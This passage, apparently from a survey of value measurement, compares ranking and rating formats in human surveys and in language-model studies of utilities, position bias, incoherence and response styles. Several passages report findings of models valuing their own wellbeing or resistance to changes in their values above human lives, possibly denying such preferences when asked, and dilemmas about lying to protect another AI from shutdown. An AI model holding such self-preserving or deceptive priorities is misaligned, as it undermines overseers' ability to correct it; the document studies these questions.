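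Hino and Imai then tried to correct both formats. For the ratings, they added a dimension that raises all twelve goals equally, to represent a habit of giving high scores, as Alwin and Krosnick had done with the parents' ratings. For the rankings, they used a model that estimates what the ratings would have been, including each person's average, which ranking removes. After these corrections, materialism and postmaterialism correlated at +0.79 in the ratings and +0.42 in the rankings. Hino and Imai conclude that the opposition between the two is an artefact of ranking combined with an unsuitable analysis.

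The corrected rankings support this only weakly. The +0.42 depends on the model's assumptions, especially that each goal reflects only one of the two underlying values. With Inglehart's original scoring, the correlation fell to about +0.26, and stable prices and fighting crime counted against materialism. Hino and Imai also dropped people whose rankings were inconsistent, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. The ratings are better evidence that people can hold both kinds of goals, although the correction for people's habit of scoring high works only if that habit affects every goal equally.

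### Matched personality tests

The largest comparison of the two formats concerns personality traits rather than values. Employers like forced-choice personality tests because they are harder for applicants to fake when every option sounds equally good. In *It's All Relative*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) combined 49 independent samples with matched tests in which people either chose between statements or judged each one separately. They used the separate judgements as the normative benchmark and measured ipsativity by comparing correlations among the traits in the two formats.

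The correlations were meaningfully lower in the forced-choice tests, but the size of the difference varied considerably. Most of the tests were only partly ipsative. Tests were more likely to be ipsative when the statements in a block were equally desirable.

A likely reason is that the total score can vary between people when some statements count against a trait. Brown, in *Personality Assessment, Forced-Choice*, gives the example "I miss important details", which lowers the score for conscientiousness. If a block pairs this with "I have a good word for everyone", which raises the score for agreeableness, picking the flattering statement adds a point to the total and picking the unflattering one subtracts a point. The total then contains some information about how favourably people describe themselves overall, but an applicant who wants the job can also raise it on purpose. Chawota and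 colleagues found this trade-off in the data. The more ipsative tests were less valid measures of their traits, but their average scores shifted less when people faked.

Adding up points also produced more ipsativity than scoring with item response theory, which fits a statistical model of how a person's traits lead to each choice. But the model-based scores stayed partly ipsative unless some blocks contained statements of unequal desirability. Lists of values usually contain only things that most people consider good, so a forced choice between two values is usually between options of similar desirability. If the result carries over from traits to values, ipsativity is most likely in such choices, which is discouraging for research on values.

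### Arguments for each format

The psychologist Milton Rokeach made ranking the standard method in research on values. His Value Survey asks people to rank each of two lists of 18 values by personal importance. *Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby, 2011) sets out the reasoning for this method, which is that people facing a decision act on the values that matter more to them, so rating one value in isolation misses what is important about it. Rokeach found that people's rankings were fairly stable when he retested them and varied systematically with social background and politics.

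Ranking also has practical advantages. Brown notes that people who choose between statements can't agree with all of them, give everything a high score or stay in the middle of the scale. They also have to make distinctions they might otherwise skip, which helps when everything on the list sounds good. The parents' average rankings, for example, spanned 2.28 points, compared with 0.93 for their ratings.

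However, ranking also makes people report differences they may not feel. Jacoby tested whether people's orderings were consistent in a 2006 American internet survey. People saw freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order in ten sets of three, and picked the most and least important in each set, so every pair came up three times. Of the 812 people who finished, about 70% made choices that fitted a single order. The others had at least one loop, such as preferring freedom to equality, equality to morality, and morality to freedom. After the November election, 652 respondents ranked all five values. The median correlation between a person's earlier choices and later ranking was 0.70, but for about 12% of people it was negative. Most people therefore seem to have a reasonably stable order for these five values, but a researcher can't assume that any one person does.

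Rating is easier and faster than ranking, which takes three times as long according to an estimate cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children*. Ratings also allow ties, which is one reason individuals' orders differ between the formats much more than group averages do. The evidence is mixed on which format better predicts other things about people. The parents' background predicted their rankings better than their ratings, but the same report cites a 1980 study of Rokeach's values in which ratings had somewhat higher predictive validity. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) also argues that ratings are more valid.

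Ranking and rating produce similar average priorities for a group but very different correlations between values. Two values can be negatively correlated when people rank them and positively correlated when people rate them. The positive correlations in ratings are probably too high, because some people give every value a similar score, and it's unclear from these studies how much of the correlation would remain without that habit.

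## How pairwise choices become a value ranking, even without a preference

Rokeach asked people to rank a whole list of values, but researchers seldom ask this of AI models. They usually collect thousands of choices between two options and calculate a ranking from them. The calculation produces a complete order whatever the answers were, so a ranking alone isn't evidence that the model had preferences.

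### From two options to a list of utilities

Mazeika and colleagues produced the best-known rankings of this kind in *Utility Engineering*. They tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. In each prompt, the researchers present two outcomes, labelled A and B, and ask for a single letter. Models can have a *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place or label, so the researchers present every pair in both orders. They sample ten answers per order, and an option's choice rate is its share of the 20 answers. If a model picks the kayak 15 times, the kayak's choice rate is 75%.

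The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each, so the researchers start with a random selection of pairs and fit provisional utilities. They then ask mainly about pairs of outcomes whose utilities look close and that have had few comparisons.

Finally, they fit the Thurstone model to the choice rates to get a utility for each outcome. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a strength $s$ instead and uses a slightly different curve:

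$$\Pr(\text{choose } x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}}.$$

A choice rate of 75% corresponds to a gap in strength of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Researchers convert strengths to Elo ratings by multiplying them by $400/\ln 10$, or about 174, so the same gap becomes 191 Elo points.

Random answers also produce such numbers. Suppose a researcher pairs each of 16 values once with every other, and the model picks at random. On average, the top value will win about 11 of its 15 contests and the bottom value about 4, which looks like a clear order of priorities. If she repeats every question 100 times, the top and bottom values will win about 52% and 48% of their contests, so the values can still be ranked from first to sixteenth even though the gaps are tiny.

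Evidence of real preferences must come from checks that coin tosses would fail. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Coin tosses would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models, so their choices had a fairly stable overall order. The checks are less informative about outcomes with similar ranks, because three outcomes picked at random from such a varied list will usually be far apart in rank.

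### How utilities become exchange rates

To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues ran separate experiments with outcomes that consist of a number of units of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country. For each good $X$, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different amounts $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Here $b_X$ is the utility of one unit, and $a_X$ measures how quickly utility rises with the amount. They left out goods that the curve fitted badly. To find how much of good $Y$ is worth the same as a given amount of $X$, set the two utilities equal and solve for $N_Y$. If both goods have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate is

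$$\frac{N_Y}{N_X} = e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}.$$

By this calculation, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, put the value of one life in Japan at about ten lives in the United States. They also put the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

Adding a constant to every utility doesn't affect these rates, because only the difference between $b_X$ and $b_Y$ enters the formula, but the slope has a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model picks a life in Japan over a life in the United States 68% of the time. If the random variation $s$ in the Thurstone formula is 1, the utility gap is 0.46. With a slope of 0.2, the exchange rate is 10, meaning that changing the country shifts the model's choices as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten.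 With a slope of 0.4 and the same leaning towards Japan, the rate is only 3.2. A large exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that its choices respond only weakly to the number of lives.

### A current ranking of people, companies and countries

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the same approach to recent models. It shows rankings from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and describes them as measuring each model's "OWN preferences and values". The models choose between two prominent people, companies or countries. The four questions about people include which of the two the model trusts more to do the right thing and whose growing influence it would welcome more.

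Every pair again appears in both orders, but the model answers only once per order. It gives a brief reason before choosing, with its longer reasoning mode switched off. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the wins into strengths, which the dashboard converts to Elo ratings centred on 1500. If two people are ten points apart, the fitted chance that the model chooses the higher-rated one is 51.4%. The data files include confidence intervals, which readers need to interpret small differences in rank.

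If the model answers both times, a pair can end only 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2. A 1–1 result means the model gave the same letter in both orders and so chose a different entity each time. The fit counts this as one win each, which pulls their ratings together. It excludes refusals, so an entity that the model often refuses to judge is rated on the remaining contests. The files use "tie" for both 1–1 results and refusals, although refusing to compare two politicians doesn't mean liking them equally.

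### What changes when models may decline to choose

Prompts like these offer no way to answer "neither" or "it depends". *Mind the Gap* extended LitmusValues, a method by Chiu and colleagues, to see how much this matters. LitmusValues ranks the 16 values discussed earlier using models' choices in a set of dilemmas called AIRiskDilemmas. The values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models.

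Chiu and colleagues built the dilemmas from 1,040 simple questions about risky behaviour, such as whether the model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed situations, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of these. In one, an AI monitor finds that a scientist AI is overstating how well an experimental medicine works. The monitor can report this, or help with the lie so that terminally ill children keep getting the medicine.

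Claude 3.5 Sonnet also listed the values behind each action. Human annotators checked 150 dilemmas and mostly agreed that the listed values supported the actions, with an average score of 4.25 out of 5. In this dilemma, truthfulness supports reporting the problem, while collaboration and protection support the lie. If the model being tested reports the problem, truthfulness wins against both other values. These wins and losses determine the values' Elo ratings.

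Because one choice changes the scores of several values, a value's rank depends partly on which actions it tends to support. Suppose privacy usually supports the more cautious action. Privacy would then rank high for a model that chooses cautious actions for some other reason.

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 direct questions about which of two values mattered more, without describing a situation. They call the order from these answers the model's *stated* preferences and the order from the dilemmas its *revealed* preferences. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but 1st in the dilemmas. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the researchers could infer little about the revealed order from the stated one.

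*Mind the Gap* tests whether forced choice caused part of this mismatch. It repeated the procedure with 24 models and added two answer options, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about pairs of values, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the rates differed widely between model families. The Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose an action, while versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model were neutral in nearly every case.

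*Mind the Gap* then compared the stated and revealed rankings under three conditions.

| Direct questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

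The improvement in the second condition suggests that many forced answers to the direct questions reflected weak or arbitrary leanings. When models could decline to choose, their remaining answers better predicted their choices in the dilemmas. In this condition, the correlation between direct answers and dilemma choices also tended to be higher for more capable models. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, the rank correlation between that score and the strength of this match was 0.58, compared with close to zero or slightly negative values in the other two conditions.

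The third condition is harder to interpret because *Mind the Gap* drops neutral answers before it calculates the rankings. Keeping them would produce many ties, but dropping them can leave very few answers to rank from. The study excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, so a model that was neutral on 99% of 1,200 direct questions would still be ranked, using just 12 decisive answers. Each answer involves two values, so each of the 16 values would appear in only 1.5 decisive answers on average. The low correlations in the third condition may therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than a conflict between what models say and what they choose.

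Dropping neutral answers also hides how often the model gave them. A model that puts truthfulness first in every comparison can end up with the same ranking as one that does so in only one comparison in twenty and is otherwise neutral. *Mind the Gap* reports the neutral answers separately, so readers can tell such cases apart.

A model can give a neutral answer without being indifferent. "Depends" is a reasonable reply to an abstract question about privacy and truthfulness, because the priority may vary with the situation. It is harder to defend in the dilemmas, which describe a situation in detail, although they might still leave out relevant facts. Developers may also have trained some models to avoid taking sides, and for those models, including a neutral option could hide preferences that a forced choice would reveal.

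*Mind the Gap* also put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions and told the model to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. The instruction may have been too complicated to follow, since it required applying 16 values at once. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a stated ranking as a model's working priorities.

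### Why a 50% choice rate is ambiguous

Mazeika and colleagues can reply that their statistical model doesn't assume that every answer expresses a preference. If an AI is indifferent between two outcomes, it should choose each about half the time, and the fit will give them roughly equal utilities, even if the ranking puts one above the other.

The reply works for a model that answers at random when it is indifferent, but other kinds of behaviour also produce a choice rate of 50%. In the table below, outcome X is labelled A in the first order and B in the second, and the model answers ten times in each order.

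| Behaviour | "A" in first order | "A" in second order | Choice rate for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers X | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Picks at random | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Leans towards "A" and slightly towards X | 9 | 7 | 60% |

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the third pattern is also a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. So GPT-4o responded to the content, and chose by letter only when the options were close in value. In a sample of comparisons without a clear winner, GPT-4o often favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

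They also found that fitted utilities predict new choices much better after they average over both orders, and they count this as strong evidence for their explanation. The evidence is weaker than that, because averaging would cancel a model's preference for a letter and improve the predictions even if that preference had nothing to do with indifference. The car example is better evidence, but it concerns one pair of goods and one model.

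In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) studied what they call *position lock*, where a model gives the same letter whatever the options are. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 20 answers to each dilemma in each order of the options. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so each option got 50%. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped labels, choosing the same option 93% of the time.

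Researchers often summarise such data with an index of how firmly a model commits to its choices. Won and colleagues take the distance of each choice rate from 50%, double it, and average over the dilemmas, so the index runs from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Flash (0.06), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.34) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.48) looked undecided, and they were also the three models that most often gave the same majority letter in both orders. Across the nine models, the index and the share of locked dilemmas correlated at −0.986. Won and colleagues warn that this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the index.

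Their better evidence comes from retesting the three models. They first used everyday software, such as Anthropic's subscription command-line program, and then accessed the models directly, with and without reasoning enabled. The table gives the index, with the share of locked dilemmas in brackets.

| Model | Original software | Direct access | Direct access, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (61%) | 0.66 (39%) | 0.64 (22%) |
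| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (50%) | 0.79 (28%) | 0.67 (17%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 (100%) | no valid answers | 0.63 (22%) |

Some apparent locking is due to chance. If a model tossed a coin for every answer, the majority letter would be the same in both orders for about 34% of dilemmas, after leaving out 10–10 splits. Opus's 61% and DeepSeek's 100% are clearly above this level, but Sonnet's 50% isn't.

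On the same 18 dilemmas, DeepSeek looks completely undecided in one set-up and fairly decided in another. It may have had preferences that the first set-up hid, or it may have formed them while reasoning. Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers with reasoning show its true values. But answering "A" in every dilemma can't show that the model weighed the options and found them equal. Reasoning also isn't the whole explanation, because the index for both Claude models rose when the researchers changed the software while keeping reasoning off, and did not rise further when they turned reasoning on.

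The software used to access a model can also determine whether it accepts the forced choice. Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 answers with direct access, but never through the command-line program. It often refused on the grounds that a single letter would misrepresent a judgement that depended on the situation. The refusals also disappeared with direct access when the researchers added a system prompt of the kind used for AI agents.

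Position lock makes options look tied when the probe has failed to measure any preference between them. It doesn't rank them in the wrong order, because averaging over both presentation orders splits the preferred letter's wins equally between them. Clear differences between models can still show up. Won and colleagues found that Grok-3 and several models from other companies firmly chose opposite sides in some dilemmas, which a model that always answers "A" could not do. But inferring indifference from a small gap in utility becomes unreliable, and the reply by Mazeika and colleagues depends on that inference.

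To check for the problem, a researcher can report how often the model's most frequent answer letter stays the same when the order of the options changes. The Center for AI Safety publishes who came first and who won in each order, so readers can run a version of this check on its dashboard. With a single answer per order, random answers would give the same letter in about half of the pairs, and a model that always chose by letter would do so in all of them. Asking the model for a brief reason before it answers may reduce the problem, but this would need to be tested.

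### When a better option loses

A model can respond to the content of every question and still not have a stable order. *Incoherent Values?* tests this by improving one option. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, a better version of A, to B. If it instead prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, its preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can represent all three choices.

The researchers took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. Of the 146 ladders, 100 remained after GPT-5.5 checked the order of their steps. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97.3% of the time.

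The models did much worse when each step faced the same outside option. The study compared every ladder with 30 such options and asked each question ten times in each order. A model passes a comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder's option never falls from one step to the next. On average, the models passed only 59.5% of these comparisons. One example in *Incoherent Values?* compares the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. GLM-4.5 Hybrid twice became *less* likely to choose the person's happiness when it increased.

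Larger models didn't reliably pass more comparisons. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1% and 74.3%. Reasoning also raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the three, from 25.3% to 58.2%. These results fit poorly with the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence grows with scale, although they compared many more model sizes.

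In this test, a fall in the choice rate from 90% to 85% counts as a failure even though the model still prefers the ladder option at both steps, so not every failure is a full cycle. A high pass rate alone doesn't prove coherence, because a model that always answers "A" would have a choice rate of 50% at every step and pass every comparison. The 97.3% accuracy within ladders shows that the tested models weren't doing this throughout.

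These results are compatible with the very low rate of cycles that *Utility Engineering* reports. A model can reliably prefer curing a disease to receiving a kayak and still be erratic when it compares several similar amounts of happiness with the life of an alligator. Its ranking is then reliable only for outcomes that are far apart. This matters for exchange rates because they depend on how utility changes as one good increases step by step.

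### The same choice inside a different task

Indifference, position lock and cycles cast doubt on whether the ranking describes the model's preferences even under the test conditions. A ranking that is accurate under those conditions may still not apply elsewhere.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they changed the question's language, spelling, phrasing or option labels, or placed it after a long software task. However, none of these changes gave the models a different reason for choosing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made the choice part of another task. Five models had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no other task. They could reason briefly before answering.

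The researchers used 50 outcomes, including money, deaths averted in seven world regions, and threats to the model itself. They asked each AI model about every pair 20 times in each context and fitted a separate Thurstone model to each set of answers. The overall rankings hardly changed: the average rank correlation between contexts was 0.96. But this figure mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease against a small debt. On average across the AI models, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. The order of outcomes about human life, animals and the model's own survival was among the least stable.

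For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choice of writing context could change a conclusion about safety. In six of the seven regions, preventing a change to an AI's own values or design ranked above preventing one human death when the model was writing a school essay. This was true for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who used only one context could therefore report that the model puts AI self-preservation above a human life in most regions, or that it never does.

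Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates differ between contexts by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They calculate an exchange rate by setting the utility of "no change" to zero and dividing one outcome's utility by another's, whereas *Utility Engineering* compares amounts. If the second outcome is nearly neutral, its utility is close to zero, so a tiny shift in it can change the ratio enormously. This may explain why the factor exceeds 38 for the most extreme 5% of pairs. The median is less affected by such pairs. When they used $1 million or $100 million as the second outcome, the value of a human life still differed between contexts by a factor of almost two.

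In a separate experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as democracy and the beauty of their people. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons between contexts. Rewording the question did so in 10% of tests, and changing the randomness setting in 5%. All five models ranked richer countries of the Global North higher when the question came with no task than they did on average across the contexts, so the plain question was not a neutral midpoint. Most published rankings come from such plain questions. They therefore describe what a model chooses when asked to compare two things for no stated purpose, which rarely happens in ordinary use.

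## How ratings distort a model's values

Unlike rankings, ratings have no fixed total, but they can still misrepresent a model's values. In the surveys of parents and voters, researchers couldn't use ratings to tell people who cared about everything from people who ticked the top box out of habit. Psychologists call a habit of answering that doesn't depend on content a *response style*. Language models have response styles too, and in many models they are stronger than in people.

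### Agreeing with everything

Suppose some models tend to give high ratings and others low ones, whatever the question. Let $r$ be the correlation that two values would have without this habit. If each value has a variance of 1 and the habit adds the same amount $v$ to both variances, it also adds $v$ to their covariance. The observed correlation is then $(r+v)/(1+v)$. Writing $\pi = v/(1+v)$ for the habit's share of the variance gives

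$$r_{\text{observed}} = (1-\pi)\,r + \pi.$$

The habit therefore always moves the correlation towards +1. If the true correlation between two values is −0.5, a habit that accounts for a third of the variance brings the observed correlation to zero. If the habit accounts for 85%, the observed correlation is +0.78.

This can matter a lot in real ratings. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models a 40-item version of the Portrait Value Questionnaire. They asked every question with the answer scale in both directions and averaged the results. The table shows each model's scores for two values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle and its average over all ten values.

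| Model | Achievement | Benevolence | Average of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.75 | 5.00 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 2.25 | 6.00 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.12 | 4.88 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.75 | 5.62 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.12 | 4.00 | 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.38 | 4.75 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.38 | 2.12 | 1.7 |

Across the eight models, achievement and benevolence correlate at about +0.51. Without the two models with the highest and lowest averages, the correlation is about −0.21. Eight models are too few to estimate either figure well, but the sign depends on how one interprets those two. Qwen 3 30B may endorse nearly everything on the list, or it may only tend to answer "very much like me". The questionnaire can't distinguish these possibilities, because it only describes people who care about the value in question.

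### Wording statements in both directions

Many personality questionnaires mix statements that describe a trait with statements that describe its opposite. An anxiety scale might include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If a respondent strongly agrees with both, that probably doesn't mean they are both anxious and calm.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such pairs to separate trait from bias in 56 models. Let $F$ be a model's average answer to statements worded for a trait, $R$ its average answer to statements worded against it, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. A trait moves $F$ and $R$ in opposite directions, while a bias towards one end of the scale moves them in the same direction. So half the difference measures the trait and half the sum measures the bias:

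$$\text{trait} = m + \tfrac12(F - R), \qquad \text{bias} = \tfrac12(F + R) - m.$$

A model might average 4.5 out of 5 on statements about worrying and 4.1 on statements about keeping calm. Its trait score would be 3.2, just above the midpoint of 3, and its bias would be +1.3. A researcher who used only the worry statements would report an anxiety score of 4.5, while one who used only the calm statements would reverse the scale and report 1.9.

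We can estimate how much of the variation comes from bias using the correlation between $F$ and $R$ across respondents. If only the trait mattered, this correlation would be −1. Putting $r = -1$ into the earlier formula gives an observed correlation of $2\pi - 1$, so the bias share is $\pi = (1 + r_{\text{observed}})/2$.

Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item personality questionnaire that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Among 20,993 people, correlations between the two halves of each trait's scale ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, which makes the bias share 9–16%. Among the 56 models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, which makes it 81–90%.

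These shares describe differences *between* models. If training had made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would add nothing to those differences, and even a small bias would make up most of them. Most of the models' trait scores were close to the midpoint, so this isn't the main explanation here.

The choice of models is a better reason for caution. Forty-six of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and five gave the same number for every statement. Leaving out those five lowers the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased. Their median bias matched that of people on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice that of people on openness and extraversion. The 81–90% figure therefore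 shouldn't be applied to leading models.

Meyer and colleagues also computed two profiles for each model, one from each kind of statement, using the personality and risk-taking measures that had enough of both. Their index of bias grows with the gap between the two profiles. It was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open models. The human figure averages over many people, whose opposite biases partly cancel, so it somewhat understates how biased individuals are.

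The same habit can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks, those with a higher proportion of reversed statements had lower average correlations between items, after the researchers rescored the reversed ones. This relationship was stronger in models (a correlation of −0.95) than in people (−0.41). On scales with few or no reversed statements, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a trait. On balanced scales, the average was near zero. The Portrait Value Questionnaire has no reversed statements, so consistent answers to it are weak evidence that a model holds the values.

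Position bias affected the tasks that asked models to choose between two lotteries, labelled A and B. The models' apparent preference for risk became inconsistent when the riskier lottery was sometimes A and sometimes B.

Some models were biased towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the researchers don't describe the bias as a general tendency to agree. A mixture of models that rate everything high and models that rate everything low raises the correlations between values just as a bias in one direction would. Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk-taking rather than values, so the size of the effect in value questionnaires remains unknown.

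### An index that measured the opposite of agreement

Statements worded in both directions are easy to misuse. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) correct an index from their earlier study of models that answer surveys in the role of real people. They had labelled the index, $F - R$, "acquiescence", the psychologists' word for agreement bias. But a respondent gets a high $F - R$ by agreeing with positive statements and disagreeing with negative ones, which shows attention to the content. The 263 Lithuanian employees in their survey averaged 2.00 on the index, higher than any model, so reading it as agreement bias would make people look more prone than the models to agree with everything.

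The corrected index is the average of $F$ and $R$ minus the midpoint, which Meyer and colleagues also use to measure bias. Even this index can mislead if a model misreads negative statements. Microsoft-Decision-1, a system that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, agreed slightly less than people did with positive statements but far more with negative ones. On "I usually resist new ideas", its average was 3.86 out of 5, against 1.86 for people. This pattern raised its corrected index to 2.7 standard deviations above the human average, which suggests very strong agreement bias. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore also report the two halves separately, and interpret such cases as misread negations rather than a general habit of agreeing.

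Misreading doesn't explain the results for the 56 models. When Meyer and colleagues left out reversed statements that contained a negation, the correlations between the two halves changed by at most 0.08.

### Giving the socially approved answer

A model that always gives the approved answer will agree with "I am kind to others" and disagree with "I am often cruel". $F$ and $R$ then move in opposite directions, so the formula counts the habit of giving approved answers as part of the trait. Wording statements in both directions therefore can't remove the effect of this habit, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge.

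The effect on correlations depends on which values people approve of. If some models lean towards approved answers more than others, those models will rate both honesty and kindness higher, and the resulting positive correlation can hide a real conflict between the two. They will also rate benevolence higher and power lower, because many people disapprove of power as a goal. This can create a negative correlation that may look like a successful replication of Schwartz's circle, where power is nearly opposite benevolence.

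There is some evidence for a shared habit of this kind. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values and wellbeing. They calculated one score per questionnaire and found the single dimension that captured the most variation between models. It accounted for 47.1% of the variation, compared with about 8% expected for 50 models if the 45 scores were unrelated.

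To find out what the dimension reflected, three psychology interns rated the meaning of 300 questionnaire items without seeing the models' answers. Two properties predicted how an item related to the dimension after the researchers controlled for the others. Models at one end were more willing to endorse statements about feelings and inner experience, and less willing to endorse socially desirable ones. Social desirability had the stronger association.

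Together, the six properties that the interns rated explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so most of what sets the dimension apart is unexplained. The interns did not rate the direction of an item's wording, so ordinary agreement bias could account for part of the rest. But Plisiecki and colleagues show that a difference between two models' scores on a value may have little to do with that value.

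Models can give approved answers more easily if they recognise what a question measures. Song and colleagues showed seven models an item and the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured it. On a score where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.69 for the 40-item value questionnaire and 0.09 for realistic answers to everyday questions, which other people's ratings had linked to the same values and traits.

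Instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to strengthen a model's reaction to recognisable items. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after this stage. The value an item belonged to explained 42% of the variation in a model's ratings before tuning and 61% afterwards. When the researchers reworded the items to make the values less obvious, the figure was 45% both before and after. All four models showed the same pattern, but with so few models it could still be chance.

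Instruction tuning also raised questionnaire scores on the socially approved values and traits in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers measured how likely the models were to give realistic answers expressing the same values, the scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. The ratings may therefore have changed partly because the models describe themselves differently. Some of the change may also reflect different priorities, since developers train assistants to be considerate, and a considerate model should rate benevolence highly. To separate self-description from priorities, researchers can have models choose between equally approved statements, though this brings back the fixed total.

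### Crowding at the top of the scale

If a model gives several values the highest possible rating, its ratings can't show which of them matters most. For example, four personas might value honesty at 5, 6, 7 and 8, and kindness at 8, 7, 6 and 5. The two values are perfectly opposed, with a correlation of −1. On a scale that stops at 6, the ratings become 5, 6, 6, 6 for honesty and 6, 6, 6, 5 for kindness, and the correlation weakens to −0.33. If all four personas valued both at 6 or more, every rating would be 6 and the correlation would be undefined.

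Qwen 3 30B rated five of Schwartz's ten values at exactly 6.00: achievement, benevolence, hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Two of these are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle. One of the measures that Song and colleagues used to compare rankings doesn't allow ties, so their software put the five in an arbitrary order and treated it as the model's real order. A ceiling on ratings can therefore produce a spurious ranking, much as random choices can in pairwise comparisons.

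Approved values are the most prone to distortion, since their ratings start closest to the top of the scale. Ratings are therefore most likely to miss conflicts between two approved values, such as honesty and kindness.

Correlations can stay strong even when answers span a narrow range. If the spread of all the answers shrinks by the same factor, the correlations don't change, because they are adjusted for spread. In the Lithuanian survey, 47 text-generating models answered 68 questions in the role of 100 real employees. For the median model, an item's answers had about half the spread of people's, yet the average correlation between items was higher, at 0.36 compared with 0.22 for people. The models' answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than the top. They chose the midpoint 38% of the time, compared with 21% for people, and hardly ever used either end. Language models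 therefore don't always cluster at the top of the scale, and researchers need to check for this in each data set.

### Comparing ratings with what models write

The distortions would matter less if ratings still predicted how models behave. Song and colleagues compared the questionnaire scores with a set of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, advice columns and forums, each with five possible replies. Earlier, 681 people had filled in a value questionnaire and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value if people's scores on that value had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their similarity ratings for the reply.

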